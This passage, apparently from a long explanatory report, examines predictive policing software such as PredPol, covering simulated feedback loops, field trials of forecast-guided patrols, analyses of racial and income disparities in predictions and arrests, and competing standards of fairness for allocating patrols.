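Officers also have to visit every area sometimes, because a filter can only work with the crimes they discover. In the urn model, an area with few records still gets occasional visits. A system that sends patrols only to its 20 top-ranked cells may leave the others unchecked. The department would also need accurate logs of where its officers had been.

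### Three hundred days in Baltimore

*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, published in February 2026, simulates the loop more realistically, using the neighbourhoods and crime records of a real city. It compares PredPol's algorithm with two ordinary hot-spot methods that use kernel density maps, one based on the past month of crime and the other on a year or more.

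Each simulated day, a method assigns officers to neighbourhoods. Each officer has a 50% chance of detecting each crime in their neighbourhood, so two officers together detect 75% of crimes. In some settings, residents also report 40% of crimes. The method adds the detected and reported crimes to its history and uses them to assign officers the next day. The eight settings combined 40 or 400 officers, data with or without residents' reports, and either all crimes or only aggravated assaults. Each setting had 20 runs of 300 days, starting on 1 January 2019.

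On average over the 300 days, PredPol did better than the maps. Officers sent by PredPol detected the largest share of crimes in seven of the eight settings. In six of them, it also had the smallest gap between Black and White neighbourhoods in how many police they received relative to crime. But its advantage shrank over time, and on the last day the long-term map was the most accurate in six settings.

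Inequality also grew in more settings under PredPol, and in most settings it grew faster on most measures. The table shows in how many of the eight settings inequality grew.

| Gap that widened | PredPol | One-month map | Long-term map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between neighbourhoods, in number of police | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Between Black and White neighbourhoods, in police relative to crime | 6 | 4 | 6 |
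| Between Black and White neighbourhoods, in share of police | 4 | 2 | 2 |

Which way the patrols drifted depended on the crimes in the data. When the data covered all crimes, PredPol's patrols moved towards White neighbourhoods in most settings, and places such as Mount Vernon and Canton got a larger share of the police than of the crime. With aggravated assaults alone, the patrols moved towards Black neighbourhoods. In most of the simulations, Black neighbourhoods still had more police on average. A racial gap could therefore shrink for a while just because patrols were moving from one group's neighbourhoods towards the other's, and it might have widened again in a longer simulation.

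The simulation probably exaggerates the feedback loop. It assumes that each officer has a 50% chance of detecting each crime in a whole neighbourhood, which is far higher than police achieve and makes the records depend heavily on where officers go. This assumption also inflates the measure of accuracy, which is the share of crimes that officers detect.

The researchers list other limitations. They treated the city's crime records as a complete list of offences and used the same reporting rate everywhere. They ignored that patrols may deter crime. They also made detection depend only on the number of officers, though officers may be more vigilant in places the software has flagged. They didn't extend the simulation because real crime patterns would have shifted, making it hard to tell which changes came from feedback.

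That problem may already affect the 300 days, which ran from winter to late October. All eight settings included the feedback, so there was no run without it for comparison, and part of the drift could reflect seasonal changes in crime.

### Is the data or the model at fault?

Chapman, Grylls and colleagues (2022) argue in *A Data-driven analysis of the interplay between Criminological theory and predictive policing* that the model can create a feedback loop even from unbiased records, though many critics blame bias in the records. They scattered simulated crimes at random over a grid of 1,600 cells and applied PredPol's algorithm. The simulated police recorded a baseline of about 30% of the crimes in every cell, and a larger share where the algorithm predicted more crime.

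After 48 simulated days, the cells had split into two groups, one heavily policed and one not, although crime was random throughout. A cell that had a few more crimes than usual by chance attracted more police, who recorded more crime there and so kept the prediction high. The researchers could see this feedback loop by day 10.

The loop did not appear under all conditions. When police recorded a larger share of crimes everywhere and extra patrols added less to the records, the cells did not diverge. Lower crime counts, modelled on British police data, also weakened the reinforcement, though the forecasts then had little relation to actual crime. When the researchers removed the records that patrols generated, the algorithm correctly treated random crime as background.

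The Baltimore researchers object that this last test changed the data but not the model, so its result is evidence against the model being the cause. Akpinar and colleagues also point to the data as the cause. In their simulation of unequal reporting in Bogotá, a simple moving average produced much the same distortions as a self-exciting model. The Baltimore results suggest that both the data and the model matter, because different models gave different gaps with the same data, and PredPol's drift reversed direction when the type of crime changed.

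The urn model only counts incidents and has no aftershocks, yet one area can still end up with every visit. Chapman's simulation used an aftershock model but produced no loop once it left out records from patrols. So the loop comes from feeding back records that depend on where officers went, though the choice of model affects how fast it develops. A city that replaced PredPol with an ordinary hot-spot map would still have the problem if it kept using those records.

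### Do real systems work like the simulations?

PredPol's main reply to the Oakland study was that its software didn't use drug offences, traffic citations or arrests. The maker of HunchLab, a rival system, also said that its crime data came from victims' reports. If PredPol's claim is true, the Oakland simulation shows what could go wrong with the algorithm, not what PredPol's customers were doing.

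Some systems do use arrests, though. A model that police in Shreveport, Louisiana, tested in 2012 used the number of juvenile arrests in the past six months as a predictor, according to Akpinar and colleagues. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026), a British study, still lists feedback loops among the risks of hot-spot forecasts and of software that recommends stops and searches. According to the study, the problem is worse for offences that officers discover, for instance by searching people. A forecast of knife possession that used past searches to choose where officers search next would have all three links of the loop.

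Brantingham, a founder of PredPol, argues more broadly that because so much crime goes unreported, police must be poor at discovering it themselves, and most of their records must come from the public. The urn formula supports this reply, since patrols barely shift when police discover only a small share of the crimes they record.

Brantingham's simulations of misclassified crimes also suggest that a little bias would be hard to notice. The estimates from a self-exciting model stayed mostly within their normal range unless officers downgraded about 20% of crimes or upgraded more than 5%. But bias within that range can still do harm, because a bias against one neighbourhood moves all of its cells the same way in the ranking, whereas random errors move some cells up and others down.

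These simulations also measured the bias only once, without sending patrols out to collect new data. Brantingham points out that a small bias could move a cell from 21st to 20th place and so onto a list of 20. Crimes that patrols then discovered there could keep the cell on the list. A feedback loop is therefore more likely to affect cells near the cutoff than those that are always at the top.

Patrols may also prevent crime, which would reduce the number of records. Suppose an area has 100 offences a year and residents report 40 of them. If patrols prevent a quarter of the offences, 75 remain and residents report 30. Recorded crime will then rise only if officers discover more than 10 of the 45 that residents don't report. Residents rarely report drug possession, so even a few discoveries could raise the number of recorded possession offences although patrols had reduced the actual number.

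Deterrence can also bias a forecast in the opposite direction. If patrols deter crime at a dangerous corner, recorded crime there falls and the software may drop the corner from its list. The patrols then leave, although the causes of the crime may remain.

Patrols don't always deter crime. *Is Crime Displacement Inevitable?* (2025) describes a study in Essex, England, in which an average of ten extra minutes of police presence a day brought no matching fall in crime.

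### Evidence from the field

The strongest field evidence on these replies comes from Pittsburgh, where police patrolled predicted hot spots for a year. In *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime*, Fitzpatrick, Gorr and Neill (2020) found that recorded serious violence was 25.3% lower there than in predicted hot spots that officers had not been told to visit. If patrols had mainly uncovered violence that nobody would have reported, recorded violence should have been higher in the patrolled hot spots. According to Akpinar and colleagues, 20,000 patrols led to only four arrests, so they produced very little arrest data that could reinforce the predictions.

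This result may not apply to other police departments or offences. Pittsburgh's officers had instructions to talk to residents and avoid zero-tolerance enforcement, and Fitzpatrick and colleagues warn that the outcome depended on this approach. The experiment also switched patrols between two halves of each police zone every week, so no cell was on the patrol list two weeks in a row, and a feedback loop would have had little time to build up. The study measured serious violence and property crime, so it provides little evidence about drug offences.

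Some evidence supports individual steps in the loop. Chicago police used the city's first list to look for shooting suspects, and any arrests that followed could raise people's later scores. In Los Angeles, most of PredPol's boxes were still in the same place a month later. A loop would produce this pattern, but so would crime hot spots that don't move. The Los Angeles study of arrests by race compared the algorithm's boxes with an analyst's, so it could not detect a loop that affected both.

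None of these studies followed a working system long enough to show its patrols distorting its later forecasts. The runaway loops in Oakland, Baltimore and Chapman's grid happened in simulations. The Markup (2021) pointed out that the Oakland study did not use predictions that police had received.

A police department could test for a feedback loop by labelling each record as reported by the public or discovered by police, then making a separate forecast from each kind. If the forecast from discovered incidents became steadily more concentrated in the patrolled cells while the other stayed the same, feedback would be the likely cause. Outside researchers have rarely been able to run a similar test because the companies that make the software have not published their raw data.

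## Does patrolling by forecast reduce crime?

An accurate forecast reduces crime only if officers patrol the places it flags, their presence deters offenders, and those offenders don't simply commit the same crimes elsewhere.

Patrols deter only some of the crime in flagged cells, and some of the deterred crime may move elsewhere. Suppose a city has 1,000 thefts a month, 50 of them in the flagged cells. If patrols deter 30% of those 50, they prevent 15 thefts there, but if a third of the deterred thieves steal somewhere else, the city has only 10 fewer thefts, a reduction of 1%. Doubling either the number of thefts in the flagged area, without enlarging it, or the share that patrols deter would raise the reduction to 2%.

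### How success makes a forecast look wrong

If a patrol at a flagged location deters a theft, police record no theft there. The prediction then counts as a false alarm, even though it was right and useful.

Mohler and colleagues saw a possible sign of deterrence in the Southwest division of Los Angeles during their 2011–2013 trial. On days when officers did not have the algorithm's boxes, 46 of 986 crimes (4.7%) happened inside them. On days when officers patrolled the boxes, 38 of 981 crimes (3.9%) did. A difference of eight crimes between counts this small could easily be chance.

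If police patrol a place where crime was forecast and then record none, the forecast may have been wrong or the patrols may have prevented the crime. A vendor could therefore explain away almost any bad forecast as successful deterrence. To tell the two apart, researchers have to leave a random selection of the flagged places without extra patrols and compare them with the rest.

### Four field trials

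Few studies have rigorously tested whether patrolling by forecast reduces crime. According to the R Street Institute, a 2024 systematic review screened 161 studies of place-based prediction and found only six that met its strongest standard. That standard required random assignment, a field test and a check on whether crime had moved elsewhere.

The best-known trials took place in four American cities and measured two different effects. *The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment* (Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) and a Pittsburgh trial by Fitzpatrick and colleagues compared patrols in predicted places with ordinary policing, so their results show the combined effect of the forecast and the extra patrols. In Los Angeles, and in the Shreveport, Louisiana, trial that RAND evaluated in 2014, both groups had places to patrol and the main planned difference was how those places were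 chosen, so these trials test what the algorithm adds.

| Trial | Length | Patrols by forecast compared with | Difference in crime | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia, marked cars | 3 months | Ordinary patrol | 31% less property crime | 73% less to 78% more |
| Pittsburgh | 12 months | Ordinary patrol in similar predicted hot spots | 25% less serious violence | 45% less to 2% more |
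| Shreveport | 7 months | Extra patrols in conventional hot spots | 16 fewer property crimes per district | About 120 fewer to 90 more |
| Los Angeles | 510 days in three divisions | Patrols of boxes chosen by analysts | 1% less burglary and vehicle crime | 7% less to 5% more |

The ranges for Pittsburgh and Los Angeles are rough calculations from the crime counts, assuming a Poisson distribution. All four ranges include zero.

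### What extra patrols achieve

There is much more evidence on hot-spot policing in general, which means concentrating officers where a lot of crime is recorded, however police identify those places. Braga and Weisburd (2020) summarise a systematic review that found less crime in such places than in comparable ones with routine policing. Crime or disorder fell noticeably in 62 of the 78 tests in the review's latest version. The average effect was small, and smaller still in randomised trials.

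The amount of patrol varies widely between studies. In an earlier Philadelphia experiment, new recruits walked the hot spots for 16 hours a day, five days a week, and crime was 23% lower than in the comparison areas. Few departments could sustain that much patrol. The ten extra minutes a day in Essex brought no matching fall in crime.

Braga and Weisburd also report that patrols did not push crime into neighbouring areas. Crime often fell there too, which criminologists call a diffusion of benefits. Ratcliffe and colleagues cite a less reassuring study of more than 130 offenders. Asked what they would do if two police cars drove past within a short time, 63% said they would wait or go somewhere else, and 23% said they would stop for that day.

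Both findings could be true. Someone who plans to steal elsewhere may not find another good target, or may travel beyond the few streets that researchers check. Ten thefts scattered over a whole city would be almost impossible to detect.

The Philadelphia trial of forecasts tested an amount of patrolling that a department could sustain. Researchers randomly assigned 20 police districts to four groups of five. In the first group, officers heard at roll call which boxes the HunchLab software had flagged. The second group also had a marked car assigned to the boxes, and the third had an unmarked car instead. The fourth policed as usual and had no access to the software. The trial covered property crime on day shifts in the summer of 2015. Researchers then randomly reassigned the districts and studied violent crime on evening shifts that winter.

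Property crime was lower than in the ordinary districts only where police patrolled in marked cars. It was 13% higher in districts with unmarked cars and 11% higher where officers were only told about the boxes. All these differences are well within what chance could produce, though the pattern would make sense if offenders respond to police they can see. Property crime was also about 40% lower in the eight hours after the marked cars left, so there was no sign that thieves waited for them to go, but this difference could also be due to chance.

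Even if the 31% is real, it amounts to few crimes. Over the summer, the five ordinary districts had 68 property crimes in and next to the boxes during the day shift, and 31% of that is about 21. Five cars working eight hours a day for 90 days patrol for 3,600 hours, or roughly 170 hours for each crime prevented. Researchers who rode along saw officers go to the station, take breaks and answer calls elsewhere, so the actual time in the boxes was shorter.

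Violent crime was even rarer. The ordinary districts had 24 violent offences in the same kind of area over three months. Districts with marked cars had 24% more violence than the ordinary districts, and districts where officers were only told about the boxes had 56% more. Ratcliffe and colleagues know of no theory that would explain an increase and warn against reading much into such small numbers.

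The Philadelphia software was also at a disadvantage because it had to flag three boxes in every district, including quiet ones, and varied its choices slightly at random in response to complaints of boredom from officers in another city. The researchers wanted to test ways of patrolling predicted places, not the software's accuracy.

Pittsburgh provides the strongest evidence that patrols in predicted places can reduce violence. Officers patrolled the hot spots on foot or by car. The patrols switched between the two halves of each police zone every week, so each half served as a comparison for the other. Over the year, police recorded 71 serious violent crimes in hot spots that were being patrolled that week and 95 in those that were not. If patrols had no effect, a split at least this uneven would happen about 6% of the time. Fitzpatrick and colleagues found no sign that violence had moved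 nearby.

### What the algorithm adds

Most of the reduction in violent crime in Pittsburgh had little to do with sophisticated forecasting. The researchers picked the chronic hot spots, where crime was a lasting problem, using a moving average of past crime, which anyone could calculate on a spreadsheet. These places had 61 violent crimes when patrolled and 80 when not, a difference of 19. A more elaborate model picked the temporary hot spots, which had 10 when patrolled and 15 when not, a difference of 5.

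A more direct test took place in Los Angeles, where the algorithm and a crime analyst each chose a set of boxes every day and a random draw decided which set officers would get. Because the draw was random, the fairest comparison is between crime on algorithm days and crime on analyst days. The Foothill division had 346 burglaries, car thefts and thefts from vehicles on 62 algorithm days and 347 on 62 analyst days. North Hollywood averaged 8.7 such crimes a day with the algorithm and 8.9 with the analyst, and Southwest averaged 8.4 with both.

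The paper's headline figure, a 7.4% reduction in crime, comes from a different calculation, in which Mohler and colleagues compared days with more and less patrol time in the boxes. On algorithm days, each extra 1,000 minutes of patrol was associated with about one fewer crime in the division. At the average amount of patrol, that means 4.3 fewer crimes a week out of about 58, or 7.4%. The standard error implies a range of about 1% to 14%. On analyst days, the estimated effect was about half as large and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

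There are three problems with using this as evidence for the algorithm:

- The random draw did not decide how long officers spent in the boxes. They went when they were free between calls. On a day with a lot of crime they would have had more calls and less free time, so patrol time and crime could move in opposite directions even if the patrols did nothing.
- The difference between the algorithm and the analysts could be chance. It is 0.51 crimes per 1,000 minutes, with a standard error of 0.67. One estimate being statistically significant and the other not doesn't show that the two differ.
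- The effect seems too large for the boxes. When officers patrolled Southwest's boxes, the share of crime inside them fell by less than one percentage point, so about nine-tenths of a 7.4% reduction would have had to happen outside them.

Mohler and colleagues suggest how patrols might reduce crime outside the boxes: an offender who lives or works nearby sees an officer, decides to lie low, and perhaps sees another officer a few hours later. This is possible, given the evidence on diffusion of benefits, but the trial didn't observe it.

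The paper estimates that using the algorithm throughout Los Angeles would save society $17.3 million a year, compared with $8.2 million for the analysts' boxes. Both figures are relative to not patrolling the boxes, so by this estimate the analysts' boxes would achieve nearly half of the saving without the algorithm. Neither figure subtracts the cost of the officers' time.

Five of the paper's seven authors disclosed ties to PredPol. The R Street Institute considers this a reason to give the result less weight. The random draw protects the comparison between days from bias, but researchers still choose which analysis to emphasise.

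Police in Kent did not patrol the boxes during the 58-day test, so the test measured only accuracy. In Kent and Los Angeles, 1.4 to 2.2 times as many crimes fell in the algorithm's boxes as in the analysts' boxes. Two of the analysts did no better than a map of the past three days' crimes. The paper doesn't compare the algorithm with a plain count of the past year's crimes. Such a count might have done nearly as well, because the algorithm also used a year of data and mostly kept its boxes in the same places.

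The Shreveport police built their own model from past crimes, calls about disorder, juvenile arrests and seasonal patterns. It estimated each 400-foot cell's chance of a property crime in the next month, and three districts sent officers on overtime to cells where the chance was above 40%. Three similar districts sent theirs to places where crimes had already clustered. From June to December 2012, property crime was down on the previous year by about 40 offences per district with the model and 24 without it. The difference of about 16 offences had a standard error of 54.

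The trial also didn't go to plan. Commanders were supposed to meet monthly to agree on tactics, but never did. Two of the three districts shared a command and focused on people with serious criminal records, while the third focused on drugs. Overtime fell from about 1,200 hours a month to about 400 after August because of illness, holidays and a shortage of volunteers.

In the first four months, property crime in the two districts under one command fell 35% relative to their comparison districts. RAND advises caution because crime in the two groups of districts had diverged by as much several times in the previous five years. Crime also stayed low in September and October, when officers spent less than half as many hours on the patrols as before. If the patrols caused the fall, their effect must have lasted well after most of them stopped.

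The model's maps changed little from month to month. Officers who received new maps in front of RAND's researchers said they already knew where the hot spots were. They said the benefit came from focused patrols and better relations with residents. The districts with the model spent 6 to 10% less than the others, but the shortage of volunteers may explain this.

### How many crimes a trial needs

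Suppose researchers choose places that would be expected to have 10 shootings during a trial without extra patrols, and only 7 happen with them. Even if the patrols do nothing, the Poisson formula gives a 22% chance of a drop of 30% or more. The uncertainty is greater in a real trial because researchers have to estimate the expected number from comparison places, where the count also varies by chance.

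To have an 80% chance of detecting a true 30% reduction, a trial needs about 150 crimes in the comparison group, and for a 10% reduction it needs about 1,500. Pittsburgh had 95 such crimes after a year of watching its predicted hot spots. RAND calculated that the Shreveport trial could reliably detect a fall in property crime only if it was at least 30%, so a finding of no significant effect there is weak evidence that the model was useless.

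The benefit of using an algorithm instead of analysts to choose where to patrol is much harder to detect than the effect of patrols. In the Los Angeles trial, 4.2% of crimes happened in the algorithm's boxes while officers were patrolling them, compared with 2.2% in the analysts' boxes. If patrols prevented a quarter of the crime in the boxes, as the Pittsburgh estimate suggests, and had no effect elsewhere, total crime would fall by about 1.1% with the algorithm and 0.6% with the analysts. To detect that difference from total crime, a trial would need more than 600,000 crimes under each method, while the Los Angeles trial had about 2,000.

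Researchers can use fewer resources by measuring accuracy and the effect of patrols separately. They can measure accuracy without sending anyone out, as in Kent, and measure the effect of patrols in whichever places police already consider dangerous. Multiplying the two gives an estimate of how much crime a better forecast would prevent. This assumes that patrols work as well in the places the forecast picks as in those police already consider dangerous, which researchers could test by randomly assigning patrols to cells that only one of the methods flags.

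### Why routine records don't settle it

Cities that use forecasts for years collect far more data than any trial, but usually without a fair comparison group. Atlanta tried the PredPol software in two zones in 2013. Crime fell by 8% in one and 9% in the other, while it rose in the zones without the software. The police then adopted PredPol across the city. If a department picks its pilot zones because crime there has been unusually high, crime will probably fall even without the software as it returns to its normal level.

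The R Street Institute also reports that several cities reduced crime by acting on risk terrain models. Police or the city tailored the response to each place, so the benefit came from the response as well as the forecast.

Los Angeles had used PredPol for more than seven years when the Los Angeles Police Commission's Office of the Inspector General examined the records. Its *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019) found that officers generally spent little time in the flagged places, and that much of the recorded time came from cars that were driving through or not in service. Overall, crime fell as police presence rose, but results for individual areas and quarters were mixed, and the inspector general warned against drawing strong conclusions. MuckRock's *Eight years in, LAPD can’t measure PredPol’s effect on crime* reported that the department's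 data were inadequate for determining how its programmes affected crime.

The problems are clearest in Operation LASER, a separate programme that sent officers to zones with gun violence. In 2018 the department logged 138,498 hours of police presence in these zones, but 51% of those hours came from cars that were not in service. Three zones included a police building, and cars parked there may have accounted for up to a third of all the hours.

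From 2017 to 2018, violent crime fell by 5% inside the zones and by 4% outside them. In seven of the 13 areas, the zones did better than the rest of the area, and in six they did the same or worse, about what chance would produce. In the last quarter of 2018, police presence in the zones was 17% lower than a year earlier, yet violent crime there was 9% lower.

Before cars had automatic tracking, the recorded patrol hours in PredPol's boxes depended on officers reporting when they arrived and left. If an officer forgot to report leaving, the total would be too high. The 2011–2013 trial measured patrol time from such logs, which adds to the doubt about its 7.4% figure.

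The department changed the programme after the review. In October 2019 the commission's president asked the inspector general to keep monitoring it "to evaluate the effectiveness" (Los Angeles Times, 2019). The department stopped using PredPol six months later, before anyone had established whether it reduced crime.

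## Who is policed more, and what would be fair?

Patrols guided by crime forecasts change daily life in the places they target, whether or not they reduce crime. Residents of a flagged block may have fewer burglaries, but they may also face more stops and searches. In many American cities, these residents are poorer than average and more likely to be Black or Latino.

### PredPol's predictions in 38 jurisdictions

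The most detailed evidence on where a commercial system sent police comes from PredPol reports that anyone could download without a password. A page on the Los Angeles police website linked to the PredPol cloud storage that held them. Gizmodo, a technology news site, found the files and analysed them with The Markup. According to The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021), the software could have influenced patrols affecting more than one in 33 US residents between 2018 and 2021.

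The reporters downloaded 7.8 million predictions for 70 places. They kept 38 American cities and counties with at least six months of data and confirmed links to PredPol. They also dropped predictions from outside the dates when each agency used the software, which left 5.9 million.

Each prediction covered a box 500 feet on a side, but the smallest areas with recent census data were block groups, which usually have 600 to 3,000 residents. The Markup counted the predictions in every block group, ranked the block groups within each jurisdiction by that count, and compared the residents of the most-targeted 5% with those of the whole jurisdiction.

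| Group | Jurisdictions (of 38) where its share was higher in the most-targeted areas | Average change in its share |
|---|---|---|
| Black residents | 25 | 28% higher |
| Latino residents | 21 | 16% higher |
| White residents | 8 | 17% lower |
| Households earning under $45,000 | 27 | 18% higher |
| Households earning over $200,000 | 8 | 26% lower |

The counts are minimums because the reporters allowed for errors in the census estimates. If predictions were unrelated to race or income, each count would be around 19. The counts for white, rich and poor residents are far from 19, while the count for Latino residents is close to it. In the least-targeted areas, the white share of residents was higher than average in 28 jurisdictions.

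The Markup's most prominent figure is that the most-targeted areas had a higher proportion of "Black or Latino" residents in 84% of jurisdictions. If this counts every jurisdiction where either group's share was higher, chance alone could give 75%, the same as the probability of getting at least one head in two coin tosses. That would make it weaker evidence than the figure for white residents.

Across all block groups, the number of predictions was fairly weakly correlated with race and income. On a scale from −1 to 1, the median correlation was 0.16 for Black residents, −0.26 for white residents and 0.27 for low-income households. These figures may miss differences between blocks within a group, though. The reporters compared blocks within 46 mostly white block groups whose populations had changed little since the 2010 census. In 36 of them, the predictions fell most often on blocks with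 higher percentages of Black or Latino residents.

In Jacksonville, Texas, PredPol's software predicted an assault at one public housing complex 3,276 times in 614 days. Police made 31 arrests there during that period, only four of them for assault or domestic violence. PredPol said the department received repeat predictions because it had set up too many shifts. But public housing was a frequent target elsewhere too. In 22 jurisdictions, more than three-quarters of public housing was in block groups with more predictions than the median.

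Ten jurisdictions did not follow the general pattern. In Farmers Branch, Texas, many predictions were for places such as shopping centre car parks in richer, whiter areas. The analysis counted these predictions as targeting nearby residents, although officers would mostly have met shoppers.

### Compared with population or with crime?

The investigation compared predictions with where people live rather than where crime happens. Surya Mattu, one of the reporters, acknowledged in an interview with Numlock News that crime isn't spread evenly. If one neighbourhood has three times as many burglaries per resident as another, an accurate forecast will flag the first more often, and the difference will count as disproportionate under this method.

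PredPol's chief executive, Brian MacDonald, defended the software in a similar way, telling The Markup that it had no information about residents' race or income and that some areas got more predictions because people there reported more crime. This is a reasonable defence for burglary, although reporting rates also differ between areas. It doesn't work for drug offences, because records of them depend on where officers look. The company said it told police not to include drug offences, but some did. In Piscataway, New Jersey, the software made nearly 9,600 predictions of drug-related offences.

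MacDonald also called the data erroneous, citing the extra shifts in Jacksonville and test reports that the company generated after departments stopped using the software. The reporters kept the Jacksonville predictions because police had received them. They said they had already removed reports generated after each department stopped using the software.

There is good evidence about where the software directed police, but very little about what happened to the people there as a result. The investigation could not show how officers responded, because only two departments supplied any records of visits to the boxes, and those were too sparse to use. In the 11 departments that released arrest data, arrests in predicted areas were about as frequent on days with a prediction as on days without one.

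### Arrests on algorithm days and analyst days

*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) used the Los Angeles trial to compare arrests on days when officers were given the algorithm's boxes with arrests on days when they were given an analyst's. Two of its three authors had founded PredPol.

The shares of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ significantly between algorithm days and analyst days. Total arrests on algorithm days were about the same in two divisions and slightly lower in the third. Officers made about twice as many arrests inside the algorithm's boxes as inside the analysts', but the algorithm's boxes also had more crime. Arrests per 100 crimes were similar in North Hollywood (5.6 in the algorithm's boxes and 7.0 in the analysts') and Southwest (10.7 and 10.3), but lower in the algorithm's boxes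 in Foothill (8.5 and 14.9).

The result suggests that replacing the analyst with the algorithm made little difference to the racial mix of arrests. It doesn't show that either method was fair, because a bias shared by both wouldn't show up in a comparison between them.

If two groups are the same size and commit the same number of offences, but officers are twice as likely to arrest members of one group, that group will make up two-thirds of arrests on both algorithm days and analyst days. The test will then show no difference between the two methods. A shared bias is quite possible in Los Angeles, since both methods relied on police records and officers from the same divisions made the arrests. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell from their study whether arrests were biased in the first place.

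A group can also be policed more heavily even when its share of arrests stays the same. If arrests double in a set of boxes where most residents are Latino, those residents face twice as many arrests, even if the Latino share of arrests does not change. The study also did not count other contacts with the public, such as stops and searches, and the Los Angeles police have about 60 of these for every arrest. Brantingham and colleagues think it unlikely that these contacts increased without arrests also increasing, but they had no data to check.

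### What happened when police received a box

*Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023) compares predicted boxes that police received with similar ones they didn't, in an unnamed American jurisdiction with over a million residents. In November 2019, the jurisdiction added two kinds of burglary to the crimes PredPol used to choose boxes for the day shift. Officers then received a new set of boxes, but the software kept generating boxes from the original list of crimes in the background. Jabri compared these background boxes with the ones officers had received before the change, adjusting for recent crime and for lasting differences between places.

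When officers received the boxes, serious crime in them was lower by about three offences per 1,000 boxes per shift, or roughly 30%. Jabri found no sign that the crime had moved to the surrounding boxes. This result is more favourable than those of most of the field trials, but the study was not randomised and had no data on where officers went.

The effect on arrests differed by race. In the boxes and the areas around them, arrests of white people for serious violence fell, while arrests of Black people did not fall significantly. Black people also came to make up a disproportionate share of arrests in traffic incidents, and there was weaker evidence that the number of these arrests rose.

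Jabri interprets this to mean that being in a flagged box makes unequal enforcement worse. For serious violence, the disparity grew because arrests of white people fell, which could also have happened if patrols deterred white offenders more than others. Traffic arrests fit Jabri's explanation better, because officers have more choice about whom to stop. These findings don't contradict those from Los Angeles, where officers had boxes to patrol on both kinds of day.

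### Amnesty's report on British police

The British debate is mainly about stop and search. In February 2025 Amnesty International UK published *Automated Racism*, a report that drew on freedom of information requests to police forces. It found that at least 33 forces, almost three-quarters of those in the UK, had used some form of crime prediction at some point. Of these, 32 had used it for places and 11 for people. The tools ranged from hot-spot maps to systems that score individuals.

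Amnesty argues that these systems amount to racial profiling. Police have long searched Black people more often, so forecasts based on records of searches and police intelligence will send officers back to the same communities. In the year to March 2023, police searched Black people at about four times the rate of white people (24.5 searches per 1,000 people, compared with 5.9). Across all groups, 69% of searches led to no further action.

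The local figures are similar. In the London borough of Lambeth, where police began using risk terrain modelling in some areas in September 2020, officers searched Black people more than four times as often as white people over the following months. In the West Midlands, where police forecast knife crime, they searched Black people about 4.5 times as often as white people in 2024.

These disparities are large but close to the national one, so they don't show that forecasting caused or worsened them. Showing that would require a comparison with the years before the software or with similar areas that didn't use it. The disparities still matter when judging a forecast, because they suggest who is likely to be searched if police respond to it by sending more officers to an area.

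Amnesty also says that the West Midlands system was wrong eight times out of ten. At that rate, four of every five flagged places could get extra searches without having the predicted crime, though the error rate isn't evidence of racial bias.

The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates British forces, replied in Computer Weekly's *UK police forces ‘supercharging racism’ with predictive policing*. It said the public would expect police to concentrate on areas with the most reported crime, and that visible patrols deter violence and make people feel safer. It also acknowledged that stop and search can harm Black people in particular, and pointed to a plan that requires forces to "explain or reform" unequal use of their powers. The Home Office did not respond to Computer Weekly on the record.

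### Four standards of fairness

People who disagree about whether a forecast is fair often have different standards in mind. Four are common:

- **Equal patrols per resident.** Every group gets the same amount of police time per person. Computer scientists call this demographic parity.
- **Patrols in proportion to crime.** An area with three times as much crime gets three times as many patrols.
- **Equal error rates.** The forecast misses the same share of cells with a crime in each area, and wrongly flags the same share of cells without one.
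- **Equal protection for victims.** This can mean that patrols prevent the same share of crime everywhere, or that everyone ends up with the same risk of becoming a victim.

Suppose areas A and B have 10,000 residents each. A has 300 robberies a year and B has 100, and the police have 40 hours of patrol a day to divide between them. Dividing the hours equally per resident gives each area 20. Dividing them in proportion to crime gives A 30 and B 10. No division can satisfy both standards unless the two areas have the same crime rate.

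Requiring equal error rates divides the patrol hours in yet another way. Suppose each area has 100 cells, and over five weeks 30 cells in A and 10 in B have a robbery. A forecast that flags half of these cells and wrongly flags 10% of the others makes 15 correct and 7 wrong flags in A, and 5 correct and 9 wrong flags in B. If patrol hours are split in proportion to flags, A gets 22/36 of them, or about 24 of the 40. Even with equal error rates, 64% of the flags in B are wrong, compared with 32% in A.

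To see what each standard means for victims, assume that every daily hour of patrol prevents 1% of an area's robberies.

| Standard | Hours in A | Hours in B | Robberies left in A | Robberies left in B | Total left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal patrols per resident | 20 | 20 | 240 | 80 | 320 |
| Equal error rates | 24 | 16 | 227 | 84 | 311 |
| Patrols in proportion to crime | 30 | 10 | 210 | 90 | 300 |
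| Risk as equal as possible | 40 | 0 | 180 | 100 | 280 |

If equal protection means preventing the same share of robberies in both areas, each area gets 20 hours of patrol, as with equal patrols per resident. If it means making the risks as equal as possible, A gets all 40 hours, and even then its residents are robbed almost twice as often as those in the other area. The first hours of patrol probably prevent more crime than later ones, so sending every officer to A would be less effective than the table suggests.

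More accurate data could show how much crime each area has, but not which standard of fairness to use. Equal patrols per resident make sense if patrols are mainly a burden that people should share, while patrols in proportion to crime make more sense if they are mainly a service to victims.

### Building equal patrols into the model

Mohler, Raje and colleagues, in *A penalized likelihood method for balancing accuracy and fairness in predictive policing* (2018), added the first standard to a self-exciting model. In their model, each cell's background rate depends on its past crime and on how many Black, Hispanic and white people live there. PredPol advertised that it used no data on race, but this model needs that data to balance patrols between groups.

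The software flags the 50 cells with the highest expected crime each day. For each group m, it then calculates

pₘ = average number of group members living in flagged cells ÷ number of group members in the city

If every flagged cell gets the same amount of patrol, pₘ measures patrol per person. The unfairness score F adds up the squared differences between every pair of groups:

F = Σ (pₘ − pₘ′)²

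An ordinary self-exciting model chooses the values that maximise the log-likelihood L, a measure of how well the model explains past crimes. The fair version maximises

L − χF

where χ sets how heavily unfairness counts. With χ = 0, this is the ordinary model. Mohler and colleagues used χ = 100 million, which sounds extreme but is needed because F is so small. For example, if 2% of Black residents and 1% of white residents live in flagged cells, F for that pair is 0.01², or 0.0001, and the penalty is 10,000. The software will accept a noticeably worse fit to past crime to reduce it.

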